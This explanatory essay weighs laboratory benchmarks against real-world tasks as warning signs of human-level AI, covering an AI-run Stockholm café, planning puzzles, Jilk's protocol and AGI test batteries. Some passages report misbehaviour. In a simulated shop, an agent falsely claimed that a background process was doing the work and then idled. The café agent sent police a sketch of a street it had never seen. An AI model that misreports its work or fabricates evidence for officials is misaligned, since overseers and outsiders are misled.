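# Laboratory tests and real-world tasks as measures of AI progress toward human-level cognition

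## What are the two kinds of test, and what would count as a warning?

Researchers have tried to compare artificial intelligence (AI) with human mental ability since at least 1950, when Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by its conversation. Their tests are of two broad kinds. In a laboratory test, the tester controls the tasks, conditions and scoring, and runs the test before the system goes into use or apart from that use. In a real-world test, the system has to achieve something in an ordinary human setting that the tester does not control, such as keeping a job, earning a degree or making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The difference matters most to those who want advance warning if machines are going to match human thinking, including governments, employers and the companies that build the machines.

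Planning is a good ability to start with, because people have recently tested it both ways.

In a laboratory test, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) 360 newly made puzzles. Each puzzle lists the objects, the permitted actions, the starting position and the goal in a formal language. In a toy version, a truck is in Paris and a package must reach London. The plan is to load, drive and unload. The real puzzles are far bigger. Some require rearranging up to 477 blocks, with plans that can run past 1,000 steps. A checking program tests every proposed plan and rejects any that fails. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 puzzles, while the best of three specialised planning programs solved 234. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205.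 When the experimenters replaced every name with a random string, to remove any clues from words like "truck" and "drive", Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

For the real-world test, Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, handed the lease of a Stockholm café to an AI agent it named Mona in April 2026. An agent is a language model with software that lets it act, in this case by sending messages, placing orders and spending money. Mona, which also runs on a Gemini model (though not necessarily the same version), had a single goal of running the café at a profit. According to NDTV's *From Hiring Baristas To Creating Menu, This Stockholm Cafe Is Completely Run*, it requested permits, found suppliers, wrote the menu and hired two people. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to the Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026). On some days it bought too much bread, and on others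 it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explains that old orders had dropped out of the model's context window, the text it can take in at one time. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November the café was still losing money and made fewer than ten sales on most days.

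Gemini's puzzle results suggest it can plan, but its trouble with the eggs at the café suggests otherwise, and neither is conclusive. Each puzzle came with a complete list of what existed and what was allowed. Mona had no such list and had to work out that the missing stove mattered. The café's losses are not a clean measure of planning either. NDTV put early trade at 50 to 80 curious customers a day, and some of the fall since then is surely curiosity wearing off. A human manager at the same address might have lost money too, but nobody ran that comparison.

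### Real work in the laboratory, and tests without bodies

A laboratory test with realistic subject matter is still a laboratory test. In *StoreBench* (2026), models run a simulated online shop for 365 days, with orders, returns, fines and seasonal swings in demand. Four of the seven models scored between 0.966 and 0.976, near the top of the scale. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models run a simulated startup for 500 days, and every model finished below a simple rule-based program. Both are work-sample tests, meaning laboratory tests built from tasks that people are paid to do. Their simulated suppliers lose patience, and their customers leave for good, only to the extent that the designers programmed them to. The two tests produced very different results for much the same generation of models, which is a reminder of how much the designers' choices matter.

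Controlled tests do have advantages, and a large part of that is that they can be repeated. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the weakest full-year result in *StoreBench*, averaging 0.496, but the experimenters ran it nine times and could see why. In four runs the agent claimed that a background process was running the shop, then waited, and scored about 0.1. In the other five it did the work and averaged 0.799. A café in Stockholm gets only one run, and it also involves people who never agreed to take part. Mona sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen to support a permit for outdoor seating, and Willison objects on ethical grounds to experiments that use up outsiders' time like this.

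Whether a task needs a body is separate from whether the tester controls the setting. An embodied task requires a body, real or simulated, to sense and act in a physical setting. A simulated maze is embodied, since the system has to steer through it and react to walls, but it is still a laboratory test. The café is a real-world test but not an embodied one. Mona has no body, and Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* describes an agent in charge of nearly everything except making and serving the coffee, which people do. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen would be both an embodied and a real-world test for a robot, while the planning puzzles are neither.

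The line between laboratory and real-world tests is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent named Luna, and SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) quotes the company calling it "a controlled experiment". The company employs the staff itself, guarantees their pay and steps in when necessary. But it doesn't control who comes in or whether they buy anything, so the shop narrowly counts as a real-world test.

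### Jilk's argument for the laboratory

David Jilk argued for watching laboratory tests in *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems* (2021). He complained that real-world tests require robotics and reveal an ability only once it already exists. He proposed a laboratory protocol of new, graded questions that most people can answer, and thought it likely to give "some window of advance warning".

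His point about robotics looks weaker now than it did in 2021. It conflates the two distinctions above. Some real-world tests, such as the coffee test, need a robot, but for others an agent with a bank account can hire people to do the physical work.

The point about hindsight is harder to answer, because by the time a machine has shown it can hold a job for a year, it is too late for a warning. But this applies only to passing the test. Failing by a measurable margin also provides information, and Andon Labs runs its shops partly to collect it. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), co-founder Lukas Petersson says that the parts of the business that do not work show how far off full automation is. A real-world test that yields a number, such as money lost per month, could show an ability approaching much as a graded laboratory score does, though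 slowly, expensively and with a lot of noise.

Jilk expected scores on laboratory tests to rise as machines neared the human level. But he allowed that a system might fail catastrophically until a single innovation supplied everything it had been missing, in which case the graded scores would stay low until it was too late for them to serve as a warning.

### Which human, and at what?

"Human-level" has at least three meanings in these debates, and they give different dates.

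Jilk meant the typical adult. He chose that standard because, he argued, a mind of ordinary ability could already escape human control if someone can copy it, speed it up and connect it to other machines. Here, "human-level cognition" without a qualifier means matching a typical adult across the range of mental abilities.

Other people take "human-level" to mean as good as an expert, because they want to know whether a machine can replace a radiologist or a tax lawyer. Still others take it to mean able to do most paid work. This economic standard includes physical labour and usually cost, since a machine that costs ten times a worker's wage to do the same job changes little.

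The three standards apply differently to the café. A typical adult would probably have checked for a stove before buying 120 eggs, so Mona falls below the first standard on that point. Many typical adults would fail to turn a profit in Stockholm's coffee trade, so the fair comparison there is with an experienced café manager. If the standard is most paid work, we can't judge until a machine can also make the espresso.

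Machines need not reach these standards in order, the typical adult first and the expert later. The best models in the puzzle experiment wrote out correct plans of several hundred steps, which few adults could do, yet an agent built on a model of the same family bought the eggs. A system that is far above people in some abilities and below them in others is usually said to have a jagged profile. A date for "human-level AI" therefore depends on whether one counts the first ability to reach the chosen standard or the last. The planning result gives no such date on any of the three standards, because Corrêa and colleagues compared the models with other programs, not with people.

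### Alarms, silences and lead time

Before a test can give a warning, the tester has to decide which score is the signal, which real-world success is the event, and how soon the event must follow. There are then four possible outcomes, since the signal and the event can each occur or not.

| | The ability appears in the world by the deadline | The ability does not appear by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
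| **The test gave the signal beforehand** | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| **The test gave no signal beforehand** | Missed event | Correct silence |

A tester has to count all four outcomes, because a test can easily look good on one or two of them. Suppose a tester follows 20 abilities, and 5 of them appear in the world within two years. A test with a very low pass mark raises an alarm for all 20, so it misses nothing, but 15 of its alarms are false. A test that never raises an alarm is right about 15 of the 20 abilities, or 75%, but is worthless as a warning. Moving the pass mark up or down mostly trades false alarms for missed events. Which is worse depends on what people would do in response to an alarm, and on how much harm they would suffer if an ability appeared without warning.

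The choice of questions can also bias a test towards either error. Jilk noted that questions which are too easy produce false positives, because a trivial system scores well on them. Esoteric questions produce false negatives, because a challenger who is free to use them can make any system fail. His remarks concern what a system can do today, while a warning concerns what will happen later, but a test that misjudges current ability is a poor basis for a forecast.

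A correct alarm is of little use if it comes the evening before. The measure of how early it comes is the lead time:

lead time = date of the first documented real-world success − date of the laboratory signal

If the signal comes in March 2026 and the success in September 2027, the lead time is 18 months. Lead time can also be negative. Mona advertised for baristas, interviewed them by phone and hired two in April 2026. If the first laboratory test of hiring is published in January 2027 and a system passes it that day, the lead time for hiring is minus nine months, and the test came too late to serve as a warning. This order is realistic, because the founders of Andon Labs told Observer they want to use what they learn in the shop to improve benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a common score).

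The lead time is often not yet known. For example, the signal could be GPT-5's result from late 2025, when it solved 205 of the puzzles and LAMA, a standard planning program, solved 204. The event could be an AI agent running a café at a profit for a full year, which Mona had not done by mid-November 2026. The signal is then a false alarm if the deadline is one year, but it is too early to tell if the deadline is five years. If the event does happen, the lead time will be well over a year. Someone who chose the signal after seeing the outcome could get almost any answer they wanted.

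### The theory paper and the road

In many countries, learner drivers must take a theory test before they can drive alone. Such a test could fall short in two ways. It might not measure knowledge of the rules of the road, because candidates memorise the question bank or slow readers run out of time. The test would then have low construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Or it might measure that knowledge well, but people who know the rules might crash just as often as people who don't. In that case it would have low predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts a later result outside the test.

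A test can have construct validity without predictive validity, or the reverse. An insurer might find that a driver's age predicts crashes better than the theory test does, even though age is not a measure of knowledge. Predictive validity matters most for a warning, but construct validity still matters because a forecast based on an accidental correlation can fail when that correlation breaks down, and AI systems change much faster than drivers do. The bar exam is the standard example. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who point out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. People who pass the exam tend to have many of the other abilities a lawyer needs, but a language model that passes may not.

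The evidence casts doubt on the construct validity of many benchmarks, meaning whether they measure what they are meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that benchmarks, unlike rulers, measure abstract things only indirectly, and that those things have no definite metric. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a 2025 review in which only 53.4% of benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks 56 benchmarks by comparing how they rank the same models. Tests of the same ability, such as reasoning, should agree with each other more closely than with tests of a different ability, such as knowledge, but on the whole they did not. One benchmark for social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

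If every benchmark partly measures the same general competence, the benchmarks' labels are wrong, but their scores might still forecast performance well. *One Capability or Many?* uses the same data to test whether scores group together as the labels imply and whether the score on a benchmark left out of the analysis can be predicted from the others. The two checks disagree for benchmarks of economically useful work. Even the second check only predicts benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, so it doesn't test whether they forecast performance on real-world tasks.

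## How can a laboratory protocol show that human-level cognition is near?

If the makers of an AI system know a test in advance, they can prepare the system for it, and a good score may show little except how well they prepared it. Jilk designed his 2021 protocol largely around this problem. He uses the term "test protocol engineering" for building a system to pass a known test without the general ability behind it. A designer studies the questions, works out a method for answering them and writes the method into the software, so the answers reflect the designer's intelligence rather than the system's.

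A very small program can make human-level cognition look near in a laboratory test. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that scored fairly well on many IQ tests, according to *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013). Similarly, in *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) thinks it fair to say that the research team behind Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat Garry Kasparov with the help of a powerful machine.

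Jilk also objected that many earlier tests measure one ability, such as creativity or game-playing, or depend on one theory of intelligence, and so can't satisfy people who hold a different theory. He considered others subjective because they avoid theory by leaving the verdict to the evaluator. People had discussed combining several tests, but he found no record of anyone having worked out how.

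Jilk missed some earlier work on combining tests. Nautilus' *Goodbye Turing Test, Bring on the Turing Decathlon* reported that about 50 researchers met in Austin after a chatbot's publicised success at the Turing test, and that many wanted to replace it with a series of tests. According to Science's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2015), the organisers hoped to hold trial competitions by early 2016. In *I-athlon*, Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016) then set out a method for designing a series of events like the Olympic decathlon, with scoring as automatic and objective as possible. *Is the Turing test Still Relevant* describes the tasks of another such decathlon in detail. But Jilk also argued that combining tests would not stop test protocol engineering, and he seems right, because designers can prepare for ten known events, though this takes more work than preparing for one.

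### Writing the questions

A tester who follows Jilk's protocol starts with a claim, normally that the system meets or exceeds human-level cognition in both breadth and depth. The tester then tries to judge how confident one should be that the claim is true. Jilk also allows weaker claims, such as that a system falls short of people in some areas but not catastrophically.

Each question is a page-sized image, and the answer is typed text. Jilk chose images because a page can hold sketches and diagrams as well as words, and because drawings can be ambiguous in ways that take common sense to resolve. People see the page on a screen, while the machine can receive it directly as data. People get pencil and paper, the machine gets the digital equivalent, and neither may look anything up. Graders use a scoring guide to give each answer between 0 and 100 points.

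The sample questions are about everyday situations, such as how to enter a house if the door is locked, why the garage door might be open when you arrive home, and what you can do with a pen besides write. Jilk also suggests arithmetic word problems, stories in which the reader has to infer a character's motive, and household repair problems to solve from a description. He adds two established kinds of puzzle, Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete a pattern of shapes, and Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader can tell what a pronoun refers to only by using common sense.

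Before using a question, the tester tries it on a representative sample of people to check that it is viable. They should average between 75% and 90%, or somewhat more on multiple choice, where they can guess. Jilk would never allow a question on which people average below 50%, or one on which everyone in a reasonable-sized sample gets full marks. Several graders then mark the same answers, and the tester drops the question if their marks differ too much. A standard deviation of about 5 points would be fine. The people in the sample should share a first language and perhaps a nationality, because few questions would suit everybody in the world. Anyone who suspects that a question depends on local knowledge can try it on a wider group with the same first language.

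These limits exclude much of what people now offer as evidence. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks cite a series of increasingly demanding achievements, including gold-medal performance at olympiads, to argue that the best language models already meet an expert level, according to a summary by Johnson of UC San Diego. Jilk's protocol would exclude an olympiad exam because most adults would score close to zero on it.

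### From the prior to the challenges

The prior is the tester's starting confidence. Part of it comes from a baseline test of old questions, which the system's designers could have seen. The rest is the tester's judgement, based on the system's mechanism and training, of how well the system would handle questions its designers have not seen. Jilk includes this judgement because a program that looked up each old question in a database could get full marks on the baseline. A system that does well on the baseline and seems to show promise of generality might get a prior of 10% to 20%.

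The system then faces a series of challenges. Each challenge is a set of viable questions that the system's designers have never seen, and different challengers should write the sets. A new group of people answers the same questions, and graders mark the answers without knowing which came from the machine. The tester raises the confidence moderately if the system does well compared with the people, and lowers it sharply if the system does very badly.

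The system, including its data and training, must stay the same throughout. Jilk reasons that one bright, motivated person could do well on a wide range of such questions without extra study, so a machine with similar abilities should too. That person sounds rather more capable than the typical adult he set out to use as the standard. He accepts the need to check whether averages over many people are a fair substitute for one individual.

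Nobody appears to have done that check or run the protocol. Searches by title, author and key terms found no published run, citation or criticism, though a citation index might turn up a passing mention. Careful protocols seem to be unfashionable in general. The abstract of a 2025 NeurIPS talk, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, notes that AI systems beat people on many benchmarks yet struggle with real tasks that need the same abilities. It attributes this partly to AI researchers' neglect of well-founded experimental protocols for evaluating cognition.

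### Five passes and a failure

With no real run to draw on, any example has to be invented. Suppose the prior is 15%. A system that has human-level cognition passes any given challenge with a probability of 0.9, and a system that lacks it passes with a probability of 0.6. Jilk gives no pass mark and no formula, so all of these figures are made up for illustration. The standard rule for updating is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

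new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if the claim is false)

A confidence of 15% means odds of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.18. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, so five passes raise the confidence from 15% to 21%, 28%, 37%, 47% and then about 57%. If the system then fails a challenge, the odds are multiplied by 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, which cancels more than three passes and lowers the confidence to about 25%.

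The passes provide so little evidence because weak systems usually pass too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) states the general principle that an experiment provides little information when every hypothesis predicts its result equally well. If weak systems passed only 30% of the time, the same five passes would raise the confidence to 98%. If they passed 80% of the time, it would reach only 24%. The tester has to guess this rate, and the guess matters more than the choice of prior within Jilk's range. Starting at 10% instead of 15% gives 46% after five passes, and starting at 20% gives 65%.

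Reaching 95% confidence would take 12 passes in a row. Even a system with human-level cognition would do that only 28% of the time, because it would fail one challenge in ten. Allowing for those failures, it would need a little over 20 challenges on average to reach that confidence. At one challenge a month, that would take nearly two years, during which nobody would be allowed to update the system.

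### When the challenges share a weakness

The calculation assumes that once we know whether a system has human-level cognition, its result on one challenge doesn't help predict its result on the next. This is hard to believe because all the challenges have the same format. Every question fits on one page, so none can reveal that a system forgets what it did last week, as Mona forgot its old orders at the Stockholm café. Jilk concedes that his protocol could miss some kinds of long-term learning.

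Suppose that half of the systems without human-level cognition have only this sort of flaw, which no challenge tests. They pass 90% of the time, as a human-level system does. The other half are weak in general and pass 30% of the time. The average for systems without human-level cognition is still 60%, so the first pass raises confidence to 21%, as before. But five passes now raise it only to 26%, instead of 57%.

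More passes barely raise confidence that the system is human-level. They can rule out systems that are weak all round, but can't distinguish a human-level system from one with the hidden flaw, so confidence never gets much above 26%. A tester who wrongly assumed the test results were independent would report 99.8% confidence after 20 straight passes.

Using different challengers should reduce this error, but only if they look for different weaknesses. Jilk gives them a reason to do so by inviting sceptics who think a system lacks human-level cognition despite its good scores to write viable questions on which it does badly. (If a promoter claims that a system has human-level cognition despite bad scores, Jilk can point out that most people do well on the same questions.) But sceptics can use only single pages and typed answers, which may make some weaknesses impossible to find.

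### Confidence is not distance

A more basic problem for anyone who wants a warning is that the confidence does not measure how close a system is to human-level cognition. In the example, it rose from 15% to 57% and fell back to 25% because the tester's evidence changed, while the system stayed the same, as the rules require. A system known to be just short of the typical adult and one that can barely read would both get a confidence close to zero.

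Any warning has to come from the graded scores on each challenge. Suppose people average 82 points on every new set of questions, and four successive versions of a system score 31, 48, 63 and 74. If the pass mark is 80, all four versions fail, and the confidence stays low for each of them. But the gap with the human average has shrunk from 51 points to 8, which a government or an employer would want to know. Jilk thought there might be an accelerating rise in the number and variety of challenges on which systems do well, instead of a general rise in scores like this one. He would also look for patterns in the questions a system fails, because they might indicate narrow training or a deeper fault in its design.

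Such a trend is hard to read when the questions keep changing. Human averages can range from 75% to 90%, so the tester should compare the gaps between machines and people, not the machines' raw scores. Even the gaps can mislead, because two questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for machines. Jilk says that it doesn't take much of a system to solve maths problems, so a challenger who asked more arithmetic questions could shrink the gap even if the machines hadn't improved. To track progress, testers would have to keep the mix of questions roughly constant, but Jilk wants any challenger to be free to use any viable question.

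A tester could also change the calculation to test a claim of nearness, for example that the system is within 10 points of the human average on every type of question. High confidence in that claim would be a warning. Another option is to estimate how often the system passes. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) gives a formula for the chance of another success after a run of successes with one failure, starting from no view about the success rate. After five passes and one failure, the chance is 75%, compared with 86% before the failure. A pass rate at least measures something about the system itself, but it doesn't show how badly the system failed.

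In *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, Jilk (2017) gave a separate reason to expect some warning. He argued that an AI would need a grasp of concepts and language much like ours to keep improving itself beyond human control. Without it, the AI could not use human knowledge to build better successors or anticipate how people might try to stop it. A new system would have to learn these concepts unless somebody copied them from a human brain, and people could assess the system while it learned.

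The protocol helps only if testers can test a system faster than it learns. Giving each version twenty challenges would probably take too long, but giving several saved versions one graded challenge each might be manageable. Jilk thought in 2017 that gradual development was likely but not guaranteed, and four years later he still allowed for a sudden jump. He also left out systems that might escape control without thinking at all like people, and the protocol could fail to detect one of those even if testers ran it carefully.

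### Judging the mechanism

Jilk defends the subjective part of the prior by saying that such judgements are common in Bayesian work and do not make the whole protocol subjective. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), for instance, applies a Bayesian model to AI consciousness, and its examples start by assigning a probability of 0.2 to each of five levels before varying the evidence on 37 indicators. The prior also matters less as independent evidence builds up, but this can take a long time. In the invented example, a sceptic who started at 1% would be at only 7% after five passes, while someone who started at 15% would be at 57%.

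The bigger difficulty is that the tester has to understand the mechanism. A program that looks up answers in a database is easy to recognise, but Hernández-Orallo wrote in 2016 that more sophisticated systems were becoming difficult, if not impossible, to assess by inspecting the program, so evaluators were relying on behaviour. Jilk had warned against relying entirely on behaviour, because designers can engineer false positives. Both points seem right, so the tester needs a prior but can't trust it very much.

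Jilk's prior is also in some tension with his own definition of cognition. For the protocol, he defines cognition as perceiving inputs in a way that leads to certain kinds of output, which doesn't specify a mechanism. According to Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, most scholars think that cognition involves mechanisms such as learning, memory and decision-making. Jilk's prior fits that view better.

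### Typed answers

Typed answers leave out movement and drawing. Jilk admits this and says he chose text mainly because it is easy to collect and score. He hopes that good questions can test whether a system understands movement, and suspects that answering some of them would require training with a body, or at least a simulated one. He adds that a system able to move around the internet could be uncontrollable even if it couldn't walk.

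That last argument supports using the protocol to test for danger, which was Jilk's main concern. It gives less support to the claim that a system matches people in breadth and depth. Someone can explain how to tie a bowline and still fail to tie one, and the same might be true of a machine. A high score on Jilk's questions would be evidence of understanding and reasoning, but not of motor skill.

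Restricting the answers can also hide ability. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that Stephen Hawking's slow and limited means of communication would have put him at a severe disadvantage in a conventional intelligence test. They also describe a woman with locked-in syndrome whom others took to be in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. A robot that could mend a tap but not describe the repair would get a low score in Jilk's protocol, which would therefore fail to detect an ability that already exists.

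### The supply of questions

A question counts as new only until the system's designers see it, after which it belongs in the baseline, so the protocol needs a steady supply of new questions. If each of the roughly 20 challenges in the example had 50 questions, and 100 people answered each question, testing one version of one system would require about 1,000 questions and about 100,000 human answers to grade. Jilk suggests collecting the answers through an online workforce such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which would be cheaper but give less control over who takes part.

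Good questions are also hard to write. Scientific American (2017) described the pool of usable Winograd schemas as relatively small and quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis as saying they were "not easy to come up with". A 2016 contest used 60 of them. The problem is worse for broader tests. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) explains that the number of samples needed for a given level of coverage grows with the number of dimensions. If questions can differ in five respects, with four options for each, there are 1,024 combinations, and with ten respects there are more than a million.

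According to Scientific American, Banavar and his IBM colleagues recommended having computers write the questions. Each question would be new, but the generator would follow a pattern, and designers who worked out that pattern could build a system to exploit it. People would still have to try the questions to check that they were viable.

Test questions stay useful for longer if they are kept secret. Psychologists keep their tests from the people who will take them, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, includes some private puzzles. Jilk proposed software that would let outsiders test a system without showing its developers the questions. This works if the outsiders run the system on their own machines. But many of today's strongest models run on their developers' servers, so the developers receive every question. The model being tested is frozen and can't learn from the questions, but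 the next one could if they end up in its training data (contamination). Without a firm guarantee from the developer, a cautious challenger tracking progress across versions would write a new set of questions for each one.

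## Which test batteries compare AI with people, and what do they show now?

Nobody appears to have run Jilk's protocol, but several groups have since proposed or built batteries (sets of tests that both people and machines can take) with a similar aim. Their usual term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is close to what Jilk meant by human-level cognition. They disagree about which humans to compare AI with. Google DeepMind and a large group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety both start from a list of mental abilities and test them one at a time. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, focuses on how well a system learns something new from very little experience.

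### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, generation (producing speech, text or movement), metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, holding back a wrong response, switching approach). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these eight. Most faculties break down further. Memory, for instance, includes both remembering to buy milk when you get to the shop and forgetting information that is out of date.

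The framework covers only what a system can do, so its tester, unlike Jilk's, doesn't have to judge how the system does it. The tester first gives the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, then gives a large sample of people the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, the tester calculates the percentage of people the system beat on each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

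Ideally the tasks are private, and an independent body audits them and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, because machines fail at some easy things, and others should be close to the limit of human ability. Jilk's limits would exclude the hard tasks, but these are necessary for a useful percentile, because small slips decide who comes top if nearly everyone gets full marks.

The human comparison group should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, such as an American high-school diploma. That is slightly more education than the typical adult has, and much more in countries where many people leave school early. Burnell and colleagues chose this standard because real-world situations require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop by adulthood and refine through formal education.

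If 1,000 people take the memory tasks and a system outscores 380 of them, it is at the 38th percentile for memory. Burnell and colleagues would say that a system below the median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses, and that one above the median on all ten is likely to perform well in many real-world contexts. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even from that result.

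These standards are stricter than they sound. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, about one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. So by this scoring, most people would have a significant weakness somewhere. The standards are defensible for machines because one bad weakness can ruin a whole job, but a machine could fail them while being as well-rounded as most people who have jobs.

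Combining the task scores into one score per faculty is also difficult. The simplest method is to average them, but Burnell and colleagues suggest that item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together, might do better. They also want error margins, because a system can produce very different results when it repeats a long task, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did when it ran the simulated shop in *StoreBench* nine times.

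Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But if a system looks up a historical date on the internet, the question doesn't test its memory. They say that the people in the sample should at least have the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but if everyone has a search engine, the memory test becomes a test of searching for the people as well.

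The biggest problem is that many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues think there are useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but acknowledge large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also fully public, so their questions may be in the training data. The paper's profiles describe three hypothetical systems.

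To help fill the gaps, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an account by one entrant, explains that general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether a model is solving a new problem or matching a pattern from its training data. The organisers promised results on 1 June 2026. A brief search found no list of winners, though there may well be one. Entrants could try their tests on leading models straight away, but calculating a percentile also requires the sample of adults, and recruiting them is likely to take longer.

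### A total with a zero in it

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) did score real models. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's, so its standard is again higher than the typical adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, which draws on a century of research in which psychologists gave people many mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Psychologists treat each group as a sign of a broad ability, such as visual processing, and divide each broad ability into narrower ones. The paper adapts ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

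| Ability (each worth 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

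The total more than doubled in about two years, but none of the 30 extra points came from long-term memory storage, the ability to take in something new and keep it. Both models scored zero on it. The sample questions ask the system to recall an address mentioned earlier that day, or what it discussed with a particular person yesterday. Jilk's single-page questions could never test this ability, and this sort of weakness caused trouble at the Stockholm café.

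The totals alone don't show the zero for long-term storage. A straight line through 27% and 57% reaches 90% in about three years, and a system could score 90% with full marks on the other nine abilities and no long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and say that such a system would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

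Even the profile doesn't show all of GPT-5's zeros. The paper divides the ten abilities into 47 narrower ones, and GPT-5 scores zero on 18 of them, which account for 30 of its 43 missing points. Its 7% for on-the-spot reasoning includes nothing for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Its 4% for retrieval includes nothing for avoiding hallucinations (confident statements of things that aren't true). Lacking 18 abilities and having the other 29 to some degree is very different from being a bit more than half as good as a person at everything.

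If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, the result would show that some scores were zero, but it would hide two years of progress because GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero.

The total score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally and concede that this is one choice among many. The weights within each ability look more arbitrary. Planning is worth 1% of the total, the same as keeping a musical beat, while general knowledge of history is worth 2%. A model that couldn't plan at all would therefore lose only one point. GPT-5 gets full marks for planning, which agrees with its result on the planning puzzles.

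The paper specifies tasks and gives examples instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand. This makes it harder to tune a system to the test, since a grader can always reword a question or find a new one. However, two graders can reach different totals for the same model.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't think a workaround should count as the missing ability. Developers make up for a model's poor long-term storage by giving it enormous amounts of text to read at once, such as all the code for a program. The paper calls this a "capability contortion" and argues that it is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues, who would test the whole system with its built-in tools, might give the same AI a much better memory score if it kept good notes. Good notes are probably enough for someone deciding whether to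 use an AI agent, but the difference between notes and memory matters for forecasting what AI will be able to do next, because notes may fail on longer tasks.

GPT-5's score of 57% also doesn't mean that it beat 57% of people. A full score requires mastering everything on the list, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from merely having a college degree, so a typical adult would presumably score some way below 100%. Burnell and colleagues name this battery among the earlier efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. That seems fair, although Hendrycks and colleagues have at least produced scores. Those scores are now more than a year old, and neither model is close to the current best.

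### From coloured grids to games without rules

The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019, are narrower and have much more recent scores. Each ARC-AGI-1 task includes a few pairs of small coloured grids, with a "before" and an "after" in each pair. For example, one pair might show a blue ring whose empty middle turns yellow, and another a blue square whose middle also turns yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule (fill closed shapes with yellow) and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules.

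ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with what ARC Prize describes as video-game-like environments. They come without instructions, so a player has to find out what each action does, guess the goal and then reach it, over several levels. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorise them. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that a model solved 30% of the games.

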